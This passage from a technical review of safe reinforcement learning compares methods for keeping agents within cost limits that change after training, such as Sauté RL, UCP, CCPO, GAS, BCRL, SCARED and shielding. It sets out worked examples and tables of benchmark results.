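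SafeAdapt preserves the old task's safety rule and does not teach the agent a new one. If a designer adds a rule, the agent can learn it while the certified ranges keep the agent within the old rule, provided that some policy within the ranges satisfies both. If the new rule replaces the old one, the ranges may exclude every policy that satisfies it. The designer would then have to relabel the actions and find a policy that is safe under the new labels before SafeAdapt could calculate new ranges. The method requires finitely many states and an agent that always takes its most probable action. It can therefore rule out particular actions completely, but it cannot enforce a limit of 25 on an expected total.

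### Whether deployed agents should keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should keep learning after deployment whenever they still receive a reliable reward signal. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for a solved game such as checkers, but say most environments are too complex for any finite training period to cover. Machines wear out, people change their behaviour, and regulators and designers revise safety constraints. As these conditions change, a fixed policy gets worse until somebody retrains it, while a continual learner can adapt.

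Their best evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, keeps training on their reactions to its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting data for the next update takes only 1.5 to 2 hours. An updated model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Both results concern rewards, and programmers can ignore a bad suggestion from Cursor Tab. Neither result shows a learning agent staying within a safety limit after the limit changed.

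The case for a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly and record how it fails before they release it. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes, so a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for continual learners. They also suggest that continual learning may let agents adapt to new safety laws without training from scratch, but they don't test this in any of their case studies.

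Their argument is stronger for gradual wear than for new rules. A robot can detect worn joints from its own performance, but a new law does not affect its reward signal until somebody writes it as a cost function and a limit. That person knows when the rule changes and can retrain and test a copy of the policy before then. A continual learner that receives the new limit while in service may violate it for some time, as the vehicle does while λ rises.

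Testing for rare harms is also difficult if the policy keeps changing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 ends in a collision, engineers need about 3,000 episodes without one. Strictly, they have to start counting again after every update to the policy. If the policy is fixed and only the limit changes, the old episodes still count, and engineers can use them to check whether the policy already meets the new limit.

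## Policies trained to obey a range of limits

A designer who expects the cost limit d to change can make it an input to the policy and train on many values. A new limit then takes effect as soon as someone enters it. How well this limit-conditioned policy obeys the new limit depends on what it learned about limits of similar size.

### A budget that the agent can see

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget, z, to the state. Each episode starts with z = d, and after each step

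z′ = (z − c(s, a)) / γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting, as in the earlier calculation of how much cost the vehicle could still incur after each fast step. If γ is 1, z is the limit minus the cost so far. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of update for agents that learn from logged data.

Costs are never negative, so once z falls below 0 it stays there. The total cost therefore stays within d exactly when z never becomes negative. Sauté RL enforces this by replacing the reward with a large penalty, −n, whenever z is below 0. The new problem has no separate constraint and no multiplier, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Sootla and colleagues implement the change as a software layer around the simulator and leave the algorithm almost unchanged.

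The delivery vehicle shows how the budget guides behaviour. Driving at medium speed forever uses up exactly 5 units, so the vehicle can afford a fast step if at least 5 units remain afterwards. This is the case whenever z is 5.5 or more. With a limit of 7, the first eight steps are:

| Step | Budget before | Speed | Cost | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Fast | 1 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 6.67 | Fast | 1 | 6.30 |
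| 3 | 6.30 | Fast | 1 | 5.88 |
| 4 | 5.88 | Fast | 1 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 5.43 | Medium | 0.5 | 5.48 |
| 6 | 5.48 | Medium | 0.5 | 5.53 |
| 7 | 5.53 | Fast | 1 | 5.03 |
| 8 | 5.03 | Medium | 0.5 | 5.03 |

These are the same speeds as in the timetable that kept every run within 7. That timetable needed the step number as an input, but here the input is z instead. If the vehicle always drove fast, z would fall below 0 after the twelfth step, and every later reward would be −n.

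To change the limit to 6, the owner starts the vehicle with z = 6. The same rule then allows two fast steps before a long stretch at medium speed. A limit of 3 is harder because the vehicle can't drive at medium speed forever and stay within it. It has to drive slowly at times, and the rule for values above 5 doesn't determine when. A policy that always started at 7 and used its budget carefully would not have been trained on such small values.

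### A limit on every episode

In Sauté RL, staying under the cost limit in some episodes cannot make up for exceeding it in others, because the penalty depends only on what happens within each episode. If the penalty were infinite, a policy with any chance of exceeding the limit would have an infinitely bad expected return, so the best policy would have to keep z at or above 0 with probability one. This is the almost-sure form of the constraint. Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the infinite penalty also solves the almost-sure problem, provided that some policy avoids the penalty altogether.

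In a computer, n must be finite, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose overspending loses 200 units of reward in total and a risky shortcut gains 1. The agent then maximises its expected reward by taking the shortcut whenever the chance of overspending is below 1 in 200. Raising n lowers this threshold but makes learning harder. When Sootla and colleagues tried values of 10,000 and 100,000 on a double pendulum, more episodes went over the limit. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary rewards in that task have sizes between 0 and 1.

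The method was also applied to PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum with a budget of 30. None of the test episodes exceeded the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO all had some that did. With the Point robot in Safety Gym, a few episodes broke the limit, and in a few others the robot gave up a lot of reward to stay safe.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a Sauté version of PPO on 16 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. Even its mean cost exceeded 25 on six of them. PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains only mean cost, exceeded 25 on seven and earned at least as much reward on every task. One likely reason is that Sauté's penalty is the same whether the agent exceeds its cost limit by 1 or by 100, so an agent far over the limit gets no signal that a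 smaller overrun would have been better.

### Starting with a different budget

Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies did about as well as ones trained specifically for 40 and 80, though a few episodes exceeded the limit. The experiments used γ = 1 for costs, so the remaining budget z could only fall during an episode. An agent that starts with 60 may often have 40 left later, but never 80.

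New policies trained with a starting budget drawn at random from between 5 and 100 in each episode kept to the budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than those trained only at 60. Another test kept the penalty but removed z, which tracks the remaining budget, from the policy's inputs. On the double pendulum, the agent spent much less than its budget and earned less reward, because it could not tell how much it had left.

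Changing the starting budget can also make training safer. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) propose Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the real one. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. In their Safety Gym experiments, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

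Two versions of Simmer adjust the budget automatically. One applies proportional and integral control to the budget, using the same kind of control as the PID multiplier. The other learns by trial and error whether to lower, keep or raise the budget after each round of training. It earns a reward for raising the budget when costs are well below it and for lowering the budget when costs are too high. On the pendulum task, both versions had fewer episodes over the limit than a fixed budget. On Safety Gym, the simple schedule combined with a PID multiplier earned about as much reward as the PID multiplier alone, generally at a lower cost rate.

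Simmer did not remove the initial burst of violations, and its designers see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Simmer also needs more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

The Simmer paper argues that agents need to observe z even when the limit applies only to the average. Its example is a robot that can cross a hazardous area by two routes that intersect. Suppose the limit is 10, the first route has a cost of 7 before the intersection and 2 after it, and the second has a cost of 2 before and 7 after. Each route totals 9, which is within the limit, but a robot that switches from the first to the second incurs 14. A policy that observes only the robot's position cannot determine which route the robot took to the intersection.

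This argument is convincing when the limit applies to every episode. If the limit is on expected cost, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past, as the linear program showed, so the only benefit z can bring is easier learning. Learning was easier with z in the experiments. On the pendulum, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging without z, but with it the mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. Both versions used the same default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

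### A bounded penalty for tasks without episodes

An infinite penalty is awkward for proofs about learning, which usually need bounded rewards. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a bounded one for tasks that continue without episodes and limit the average cost per step. Their extra state variable starts at 0 and tracks the total violation so far:

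z′ = z + c(s, a) − d.

Each step's reward then falls by Φ(z′) − Φ(z). The function Φ is 0 for negative z, rises as Λz²/(2W) up to z = W, and is then linear with slope Λ. Its slope is the penalty for one more unit of cost. Over 10,000 steps, with a slack of 0.5 per step, the paper's formulas give W = 100 and Λ = 4, so the slope is 0 at z = 0, about 2 at z = 50, and 4 at z = 100 or more.

The penalty weight acts like a multiplier but is a fixed function of a state the agent observes. A changing multiplier would alter the reward the agent plans for, which weakened earlier guarantees. Over a whole run, the penalties cancel except for the last, so the total deduction is Φ of the final z. Yu and colleagues prove that regret and total violation over T steps both grow as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one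 to achieve this for a broad class of continuing tasks.

The proof requires finitely many states, known reward and cost functions, and a known slack. Steps below the limit can also offset steps above it, so the proof does not protect against a run of high-cost steps the way Sauté RL is meant to. If the limit d changed, the agent could keep its estimates of the transition probabilities, because d affects only the update of z, but it would still have to plan again.

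### One policy for budgets from 0 to 30

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also replace the flat penalty, but they keep the remaining budget as an input. Their algorithm, utility-constrained policies (UCP), is designed to reduce the expected overrun to almost zero. The expected overrun is E[max(0, C − b)], where C is an episode's cost and b is its budget. Larger overruns count for more, and an episode that stays below its budget does not offset an overrun in another. Suppose an agent with 5 units left will incur no further cost with probability 0.9 and a cost of 15 with probability 0.1. The mean further cost is 1.5, which is within the remaining budget, but the expected overrun is 1. The cost critic therefore has to predict the distribution of future costs, not just their mean.

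Each training episode starts with one of 31 budgets, from 0 to 30, and each budget has its own multiplier. UCP does not divide z by γ. With γ = 0.99, this division would multiply an unspent budget by about 23,000 over 1,000 steps, so the agent would have to learn over a very wide range of values. A version of UCP that did divide by γ performed much worse.

The table compares one UCP policy with four policies that Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained separately, one for each budget. In the task, a car has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

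| Budget | One policy: return | One policy: mean cost | Separate policies: return | Separate policies: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 6.4 | 28.8 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 30.1 | 2.9 |

The single policy achieved a higher return at every budget, although it trained for only as many steps as each of the other four. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suspect that training on various budgets gave the agent more varied experience. However, the single policy was more likely to exceed its budget. At a budget of 25, it did so in 9.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.7 per cent for the policy trained only at 25. On tasks where running robots must keep to a speed limit, the budget made little difference to the return.

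Training on a range worked less well when the algorithm constrained the mean cost instead of the expected overrun. On the harder version of Circle with the car, the single policy then had a mean cost of 83.9 at a budget of 25, while the separately trained policy had 7.9.

The spacing of the training budgets also mattered. In one test, Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained the car on only four budgets: 0, 10, 20 and 30. At a budget of 5, its return was 0.1, compared with 30.1 after training on all 31 budgets. Its mean cost was 0.5, so it stayed within the budget by doing almost nothing useful.

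### Learning from data at a few limits

Yao and colleagues give the policy the limit itself, which stays the same throughout the episode, and constrain the expected total cost. Their algorithm, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), is designed to cover many limits with data from only a few. It works as follows:

1. Several agents collect data, each under its own limit, such as 20, 40 or 60.
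2. Two critics learn to predict future reward and cost for any limit. Each multiplies features of the state and action by features of the limit and adds up the results: Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · w(d).
3. For each limit that the policy should handle, the algorithm solves a convex problem with two unknowns, the multiplier λ and a trust-region multiplier η. The solution gives a target policy.
4. A single neural network, with d as an extra input, learns to imitate all the target policies. This is supervised learning, because the network has correct outputs to copy.

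The target policy in step 3 has the same form as in FOCOPS, so a larger λ makes costly actions less likely. In the FOCOPS example, if a loose limit gives λ = 0.5 and a strict one gives λ = 2, the network learns to choose the costly action 66 per cent of the time under the loose limit and 21 per cent of the time under the strict one.

CCPO calculates λ from the critics rather than from an agent's measured cost, so it can include limits under which no agent has collected data. Its accuracy at those limits depends on how well the critics generalise.

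Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the violation at such limits, under several assumptions. The critics of the optimal policy must split exactly into the two sets of features, and the features of states and actions must be bounded. Each feature of the limit must be a polynomial in d plus normally distributed noise. The limits used to collect data must divide the range evenly. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1/N^β, where N is the number of those limits and β increases with the degree of the polynomial.

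The polynomial assumption is doubtful wherever the best behaviour changes abruptly. No polynomial has a kink like the one in the graph of the delivery vehicle's best reward, so the noise term would have to account for an error that is systematic rather than random.

### How CCPO compares with simpler methods

Yao and colleagues collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. In some tasks, simulated robots ran along a track and incurred costs for leaving it or going too fast. In others, they ran in a circle that was partly unsafe. One simpler method gave the limit to SAC-Lagrangian as an extra input, without CCPO's critics or target policies. Another trained separate TRPO-Lagrangian policies at 20, 40 and 60 and interpolated between them. The table shows the average violation over all 13 limits, with the average reward in brackets.

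| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian with the limit as input | Interpolated TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 5.32 (774) | 4.50 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 12.18 (332) | 7.84 (461) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 13.24 (694) | 6.55 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 8.66 (356) | 47.97 (462) |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 8.47 (616) | 0.22 (630) |

CCPO had the lowest violation of the three on four of the five tasks. The results for SAC-Lagrangian show that adding the limit to the inputs is not enough when the data come from only three limits. CCPO's split critics account for much of the difference, as its violation on Drone-Circle rose from 0.32 to 8.67 without them.

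Interpolation failed badly on Drone-Run. For a limit of 30, it averages the actions of the policies trained for limits of 20 and 40. For a limit of 10, it takes 1.5 times the action of the policy for 20 and subtracts half the action of the policy for 40. The result can be a motor command that neither policy would choose, and a drone's response to motor commands is highly nonlinear. The average violation was 60 at the ten limits without a trained policy, and the reported averages imply that it was about 7 at the three trained limits. Training at six limits instead of three reduced the overall average from 48 to 30, which is still far above CCPO's.

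A designer could instead toss a coin before each episode to choose between the two policies. The expected cost would be exactly halfway between theirs, however complicated the robot. Yao and colleagues did not test this, and it would do poorly on their measure of the excess cost in each episode. If the policies for limits of 20 and 40 reached those limits, half of the episodes would exceed a limit of 30 by about 10.

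On Ant-Run, interpolation was much safer than CCPO and earned only 5 per cent less reward. Yao and colleagues rank safety above reward, so interpolation was the better method there by their own standard. This result also contradicts their statement that every simpler method fails on robots with many sensors and joints. CCPO also takes more computation than a Lagrangian method because it has to solve the convex problems in step 3. A designer would do well to try interpolation on the actual robot before choosing CCPO.

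### Limits outside the trained range

Four of the limits in Yao and colleagues' test (10, 15, 65 and 70) lie outside the range of 20 to 60 they used to collect data. They plot reward and cost at every limit and report that CCPO's performance changes smoothly with the limit. Its average violation over the ten untrained limits was 0.33 on Drone-Run and 3.25 on Ant-Run, so its average over these four was at most about 0.8 and 8, respectively. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested UCP only inside its training range, and they require the designer to know a sensible range in advance. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a more ambitious goal, an agent that keeps to a user-chosen budget even on tasks unlike those in training, without changing its weights.

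A neural network outputs an action even when no policy can meet the limit. With a budget of 0, the UCP car still had a mean cost of 1.5, and the policy's output gave no sign that it would exceed the budget. The designer has to test each new limit or restrict the inputs to limits already tested.

If the limit changes in the middle of an episode, a policy that takes the remaining budget as input has an advantage. Suppose the limit falls from 25 to 15 after the agent has incurred a cost of 12. With γ = 1, subtracting 10 from z reduces it from 13 to 3, which is the correct new budget. CCPO's input would change from 25 to 15, but its policy would not take into account the cost of 12 already incurred. If the agent had already incurred a cost of 20, no policy could meet the new limit in that episode.

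### Several limits and new costs

Sauté RL's original experiments have only one constraint. Each further constraint adds a budget to the state, and Sootla and colleagues warn that combining the penalties could be difficult. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of UCP with three budgets on a task where the car must avoid hazards and avoid touching vases or knocking them about. With all three budgets at 0, the return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.4 and the hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9. With every budget at 15, the return was 14.2 and the total cost was 12.5. Ordinary UCP, which has a single budget, had a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2.

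Separate budgets let the designer tighten one rule and relax another after training. But the agent needs experience with combinations of budgets, and three budgets with 31 levels each have 29,791 combinations. The agent also has no input for a constraint that the designer left out of training.

Changing the input does not help with a new cost function either. Suppose a robot has learned that red floor costs 1 per step, and the rule changes so that blue floor costs 1 and red floor is free. The designer can correct the update of z so that it tracks the remaining budget accurately, but the policy has learned to respond to a low budget by avoiding red floor. As the robot crosses blue floor and uses up its budget, it will try harder to avoid red floor and may keep crossing blue. CCPO has the same problem because its cost critic and target policies reflect the old costs.

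SafeDSR, which Girstl and colleagues designed for this kind of change, also needs some new training. It compares the values of all available actions at every step, which is impractical for a robot with continuous motor commands. Girstl and colleagues also expect difficulties in complex environments, where it is hard to find features whose weighted sum predicts costs.

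## Learning from logged data for any limit

To learn a limit-conditioned policy, an agent usually has to practise under many limits, and it sometimes exceeds them. Offline reinforcement learning suits tasks where such practice would be dangerous, because the agent learns from a log of past behaviour and does not act until it is deployed. Ships cannot practise near misses in the crowded Singapore Strait, as *Beyond Hard Constraints* points out, but they broadcast their positions, which leaves a detailed record.

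A log can also be used to train for different limits, because each recorded run is an example for any limit at or above its cost. Suppose a delivery robot's log contains a trip with a reward of 80 and a cost of 12. The trip shows how to earn 80 under a limit of 12, 20 or 50. If the robot had earned 30 at a cost of 5 partway through, the rest of the trip shows how to earn another 50 with a remaining budget of 7. A designer can label every step with its remaining reward and cost by adding up the recorded values. If the cost function changes, the designer can relabel the log, as in re-optimisation, and train a new policy without sending the robot out.

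An agent trained only on logged data cannot reliably learn behaviour that is missing from the log. A critic usually learns by assuming that the agent will take the best action in the next state. If nobody ever took some action there, its predicted value is a guess, and choosing the highest prediction favours guesses that are too high. An agent that acts in the environment soon discovers such mistakes, but an offline agent cannot test its predictions. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. If every logged trip had a total cost of at least 10, the log provides little evidence about how to stay within a limit of 5.

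### Asking a sequence model for a reward and a cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT), which Zuxin Liu, Zijian Guo and colleagues published in 2023, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, instead of critics. The network receives the recent states and actions, along with the reward and cost still to come in the logged run at each step. It learns to predict the next action in the log.

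At deployment, the user gives CDT a target reward and a target cost for the whole episode, and a program subtracts each step's reward and cost from these targets. The cost target changes like Sauté RL's remaining budget, but CDT has no penalty for exceeding it. CDT imitates what the logged agents did when that much reward and cost were still to come in their episodes.

The reward and cost targets can be incompatible. With a limit of 3, the best policy for the delivery vehicle earns 6.4. If its owner asks for a reward of 8.8 at a cost of 3, the logged runs cannot match the request on average. Runs that earned 8.8 had a cost of about 7, and runs with a cost of 3 earned much less. CDT gives the two targets equal priority, so it may exceed the limit to pursue the reward, or do badly on both.

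*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises this lack of priority for safety. To prepare the network for unrealistic requests, CDT changes the targets attached to some training runs. *GAS* accepts that this makes CDT more robust, but objects that it also teaches the network false information about what those runs achieved.

A changed limit therefore also requires a new reward target. In tests on a task where an ant runs in a circle, Liu and colleagues raised the reward target from 160 to 400 as the limit rose from 20 to 180. A user new to the task would not know these figures.

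### Combining pieces of different runs

CDT also has trouble with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different runs. Suppose a log holds one trip along each of the two intersecting routes from the discussion of Simmer. Each trip has a cost of 9, but combining their lower-cost parts would give a trip with a cost of only 2 + 2 = 4. CDT learns to imitate whole trips, and the log contains none with a cost that low.

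CDT's memory of earlier steps is supposed to help it choose actions, but it may tie the network to the run it is imitating. Liu and colleagues trained CDT to remember either one step or ten on a task where a car drives in a circle. The results were almost the same under three different limits. Their own method, Goal-Assisted Stitching (GAS), therefore replaces the transformer with a simpler network that sees only the current state. Training works as follows:

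1. GAS cuts each logged run into segments of every length and records the reward and cost of each. A run of 200 steps contains 20,100 segments.
2. It gives each segment random targets. The reward target is within 10 per cent of what the segment earned, and the cost target lies anywhere between the segment's cost and the maximum. A segment with a cost of 5 can therefore serve as an example for a limit of 5, 20 or 50.
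3. Two networks, the goal functions, learn to predict the highest reward that the log supports within the cost target, and the cost that goes with it.
4. The policy learns to copy logged actions. Actions from segments that beat the predicted reward count for more, and those where the predicted cost exceeds the target count for nothing.

The goal functions are fitted by expectile regression rather than set to the best segment's result, which may have been due to luck. Expectile regression gives a weight of α to results above the prediction and 1 − α to results below it. If half of the segments earned 0 and half earned 10, the prediction is 5 at α = 0.5, 8 at α = 0.8 and 9.9 at α = 0.99. A prediction of 8 is sensible if the better segments used a better action, but too optimistic if the segments differed only by chance. GAS exceeded its limits on a drone task with α = 0.99. Liu and colleagues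 used 0.8 for their main results.

The experiments compared GAS with CDT and seven other methods on 12 tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows averages for the eight tasks from one of the two benchmarks. Reward is a fraction of the highest reward in the log, and cost is a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 violates the limit.

| Limit, as a share of the highest logged cost | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | GAS: reward | GAS: cost |
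|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight (10–30%) | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Loose (70–90%) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Under tight limits, GAS earned almost the same reward as CDT at a much lower cost. Its mean cost was within the limit on all 12 tasks, while CDT's was within it on four. Under loose limits, CDT used less of the limit than GAS did. On one drone task, CDT used 48 per cent of the limit and earned a reward of 0.70, while GAS used 92 per cent and earned 0.89. The results also show that under tight limits another safe method earned more than GAS on four of the 12 tasks, although Liu and colleagues state that GAS alone was both safe and best on every task.

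GAS was also less sensitive to unrealistic reward targets. With the limit at 20 per cent of the highest logged cost, it stayed safe as the reward target rose. Without the random targets in step 2, it was safe only for a narrow range of reward targets.

Training GAS on the car's circle task took 8 hours 20 minutes. CPQ, an older offline method, took 2 hours 19 minutes but has to be trained again for each limit, so GAS saves computing time once a designer needs four or more limits.

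However, GAS could not reliably find the trip with a cost of 4 in the two-route example. The costs in its training data come from logged segments, and every logged trip from the start to the destination had a cost of 9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation, saying that GAS selects better segments from safe data but does not build new safe runs by combining safe and unsafe ones.

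### Choosing among affordable actions

A cost critic can find the lower-cost trip, because it adds the lowest cost of reaching the intersection to the lowest cost from there on. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses such a critic in budget-conditioned reachability learning (BCRL). The critic ignores reward and learns Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost still possible after action a in state s. The agent then maximises reward using only actions for which Q*(s, a) is at most the remaining budget, δ.

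Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough when nothing is random, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the budget is 6, and a zero-cost action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest expected future cost is 2 or one where it is 8. The lowest expected cost of taking the action is 5, which is within the budget. The budget is still 6 in both states, so the agent may incur a cost of 6 in the first, but it must incur at least 8 in the second. The average is then at least 7, which exceeds the budget.

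BCRL therefore uses a different update:

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ,

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. Without discounting, the example has 6 − 5 = 1 unit to spare, so the new budget is 3 in the first state and 9 in the second, and the average is exactly 6. A proof shows that every policy that follows this rule keeps its expected total cost within the limit. The rule protects only the average, since an unlucky run may cost 9. It can also exclude some policies that would have been feasible.

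The critic does not depend on the limit, and the policy receives δ as an input, so a new limit changes only the starting budget. Unlike the policies in the previous section, the critic can also show that a limit is impossible to meet, because no policy can meet a limit lower than the average of V* over the starting states. A learned critic only estimates V*, so this check can be wrong.

In the offline version, BCRL gives each logged step a random budget large enough to cover the logged action's cost, then trains a policy on these steps with a standard offline algorithm. Training favours actions within the budget, but the agent can still choose one that exceeds it. The test program also recalculated the budget at each step from the actual cost so far and the number of steps left, instead of using the update above. The proof therefore does not apply to the neural-network policies in the benchmark.

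### BCRL's results

The first test was a small grid world with a known model, where linear programming gives the exact optimum. The agent had to reach a goal, but its moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. BCRL met both cost limits tested whenever a feasible policy existed. Its reward was slightly below the optimum when moves were unreliable, and the gap closed as they became more reliable.

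The larger test covered 38 benchmark tasks with three limits each. The table compares BCRL with CDT, using the same cost scale as before.

| Tasks | CDT: reward | CDT: cost | BCRL: reward | BCRL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9 tasks) | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

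BCRL's mean cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, while CDT's was on 21 of them. BCRL also earned far more reward than CDT in the driving simulator, but on the other benchmarks its lower costs came with lower reward. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well above the limit.

These results also depend on careful tuning. On a task where a ball runs along a track, changing α for the reward critic from 0.5 to 0.6 raised BCRL's cost from 0.07 to 3.30 times the limit. A designer who has only a log cannot discover such a failure without running the policy. The cost critic matters just as much. When the researchers stopped its training after a fifth of the usual steps, the cost on one car task rose from 0.50 to 2.79 times the limit. They describe the effect of a weaker critic as minor, which is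 true of some tasks but not this one.

BCRL trains in 7 to 18 minutes on average, compared with two to three hours for several competing methods. If a cost function changes, a designer who has a suitable log could relabel it with the new costs and retrain within half an hour.

For the ship-navigation test, the researchers used about 125,000 recorded voyages by tankers and cargo ships. The agent earned a reward of 100 for coming within 200 metres of its destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each step within 555 metres of another ship. The test used the most congested fifth of the scenarios. Human captains were this close to another ship 30 per cent of the time, and BCRL 26 per cent. BCRL reached the destination in 88 per cent of voyages, and its course differed from the captains' by about 52 metres on average. CAPS, which switches between several trained policies according to the remaining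 budget, was close to other ships 23 per cent of the time but completed 73 per cent of its voyages.

The improvement over the captains is modest, and BCRL failed to arrive in 12 per cent of voyages, whereas every recorded voyage reached its goal. The other ships replayed their recorded courses, so they could not react to the agent. The published figures do not compare several limits, so they show little about how a ship would respond to a stricter one.

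### Adapting from the agent's own history

GAS and BCRL can accept a new limit, but they must be retrained when the costs move to different places. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an agent can learn the new costs from experience while its network weights stay fixed. Its method, SCARED, trains a transformer that receives the states, actions, rewards and costs of all the agent's recent episodes, along with the remaining budget. As this history grows, the agent can avoid places where it has incurred a cost.

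SCARED learns this skill by acting in many simulated tasks rather than from logged data. One multiplier covers all the episodes in a task, and the penalty applies only to episodes that exceed the budget. The worst episode determines how much the multiplier rises. If training converges to a fixed point, the policy is feasible and optimal under the theorem's assumptions. However, there is no proof that training converges, and no bound on the cost in unfamiliar tasks.

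In the simplest task, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles and observes only its own position. It earns 1 for reaching a hidden goal and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. Most obstacles and goals are near the centre during training but near the edges during testing, so the agent cannot succeed just by blending layouts from training. It has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps to adapt. Two similar tasks use the simulated Point and Car robots with no obstacle sensors. In two easier tasks, running robots face target speeds that were left out of training but lie within the training range.

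The researchers tested 100 budgets per environment, from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 for Point and Car, and 0 to 5 for the runners. In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes. Larger budgets led to higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. On the grid, training had covered budgets from 1 to 15, so the test showed adaptation to new layouts but did not include budgets outside the trained range.

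The main competitor, Safe AD, does learn from logs. It builds on CDT and imitates the whole learning history of PPO-Lagrangian agents, including their early mistakes. On the grid, it adapted more slowly than SCARED, although it used about 4 million steps of experience to SCARED's 1 million and a network four times as large. Its return also tended to fall as the budget rose. With Point and Car, its return improved but its cost did not fall. With the running ant, its cost rose and its return declined. When the researchers cut its grid data to 5 per cent, it behaved randomly in the new layouts.

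The SCARED paper warns that the method needs a working cost signal and a suitable budget, which may take expert knowledge to choose. The method offers no protection against hazards the cost function leaves out or against deliberate interference, and the paper recommends human oversight and other safety mechanisms. The agent also has to step on hidden obstacles to learn where they are, so the method is unsuitable wherever a single collision could do permanent harm.

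## Filters that check each action

In the methods so far, the policy has to learn the rule. A designer can instead put the rule in a separate component, an action filter, which checks every action the policy proposes. The filter lets the action through, replaces it or corrects it. When the rule changes, the designer changes the filter and can leave the policy as it is.

### A shield built from a rule and a rough model

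Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call their filter a shield and illustrate it with a hot-water tank. The agent should learn to save energy by opening and closing the inflow valve, although nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The safety rule is exact. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Building the shield takes four steps:

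1. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always above 0".
2. The designer supplies a rough model that covers everything the environment might do. For the tank, it is enough to know that up to 1 litre per second flows out and that 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.
3. A program combines the rule and the model into a game. The environment chooses the flows, the controller chooses the valve setting, and the controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. The tank's game has 602 states.
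4. The program finds the states from which the controller can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of them.

The last step makes the shield act early enough. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. If the owner lowers the maximum level from 100 to 80 litres, solving the game again lowers this threshold to 73 litres.

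A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe actions after the policy has chosen. Replacement also works on a trained policy, and the policy needs no information about the shield. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. An agent that trains behind such a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

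The main drawback is the computation required. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, explain that computing a shield in advance means checking every action in every reachable state, which takes too long in large environments. A shield can instead check just the next few steps while the agent runs, but the check may not finish before the agent has to act. Their survey also covers probabilistic shields, for environments where no action is certain to be safe. These block any action whose probability of satisfying the rule is below a threshold.

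### Moving to the nearest allowed action

When a robot's motor commands are continuous numbers, a small correction is often enough. The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018 therefore replaces the proposed action with the nearest allowed one.

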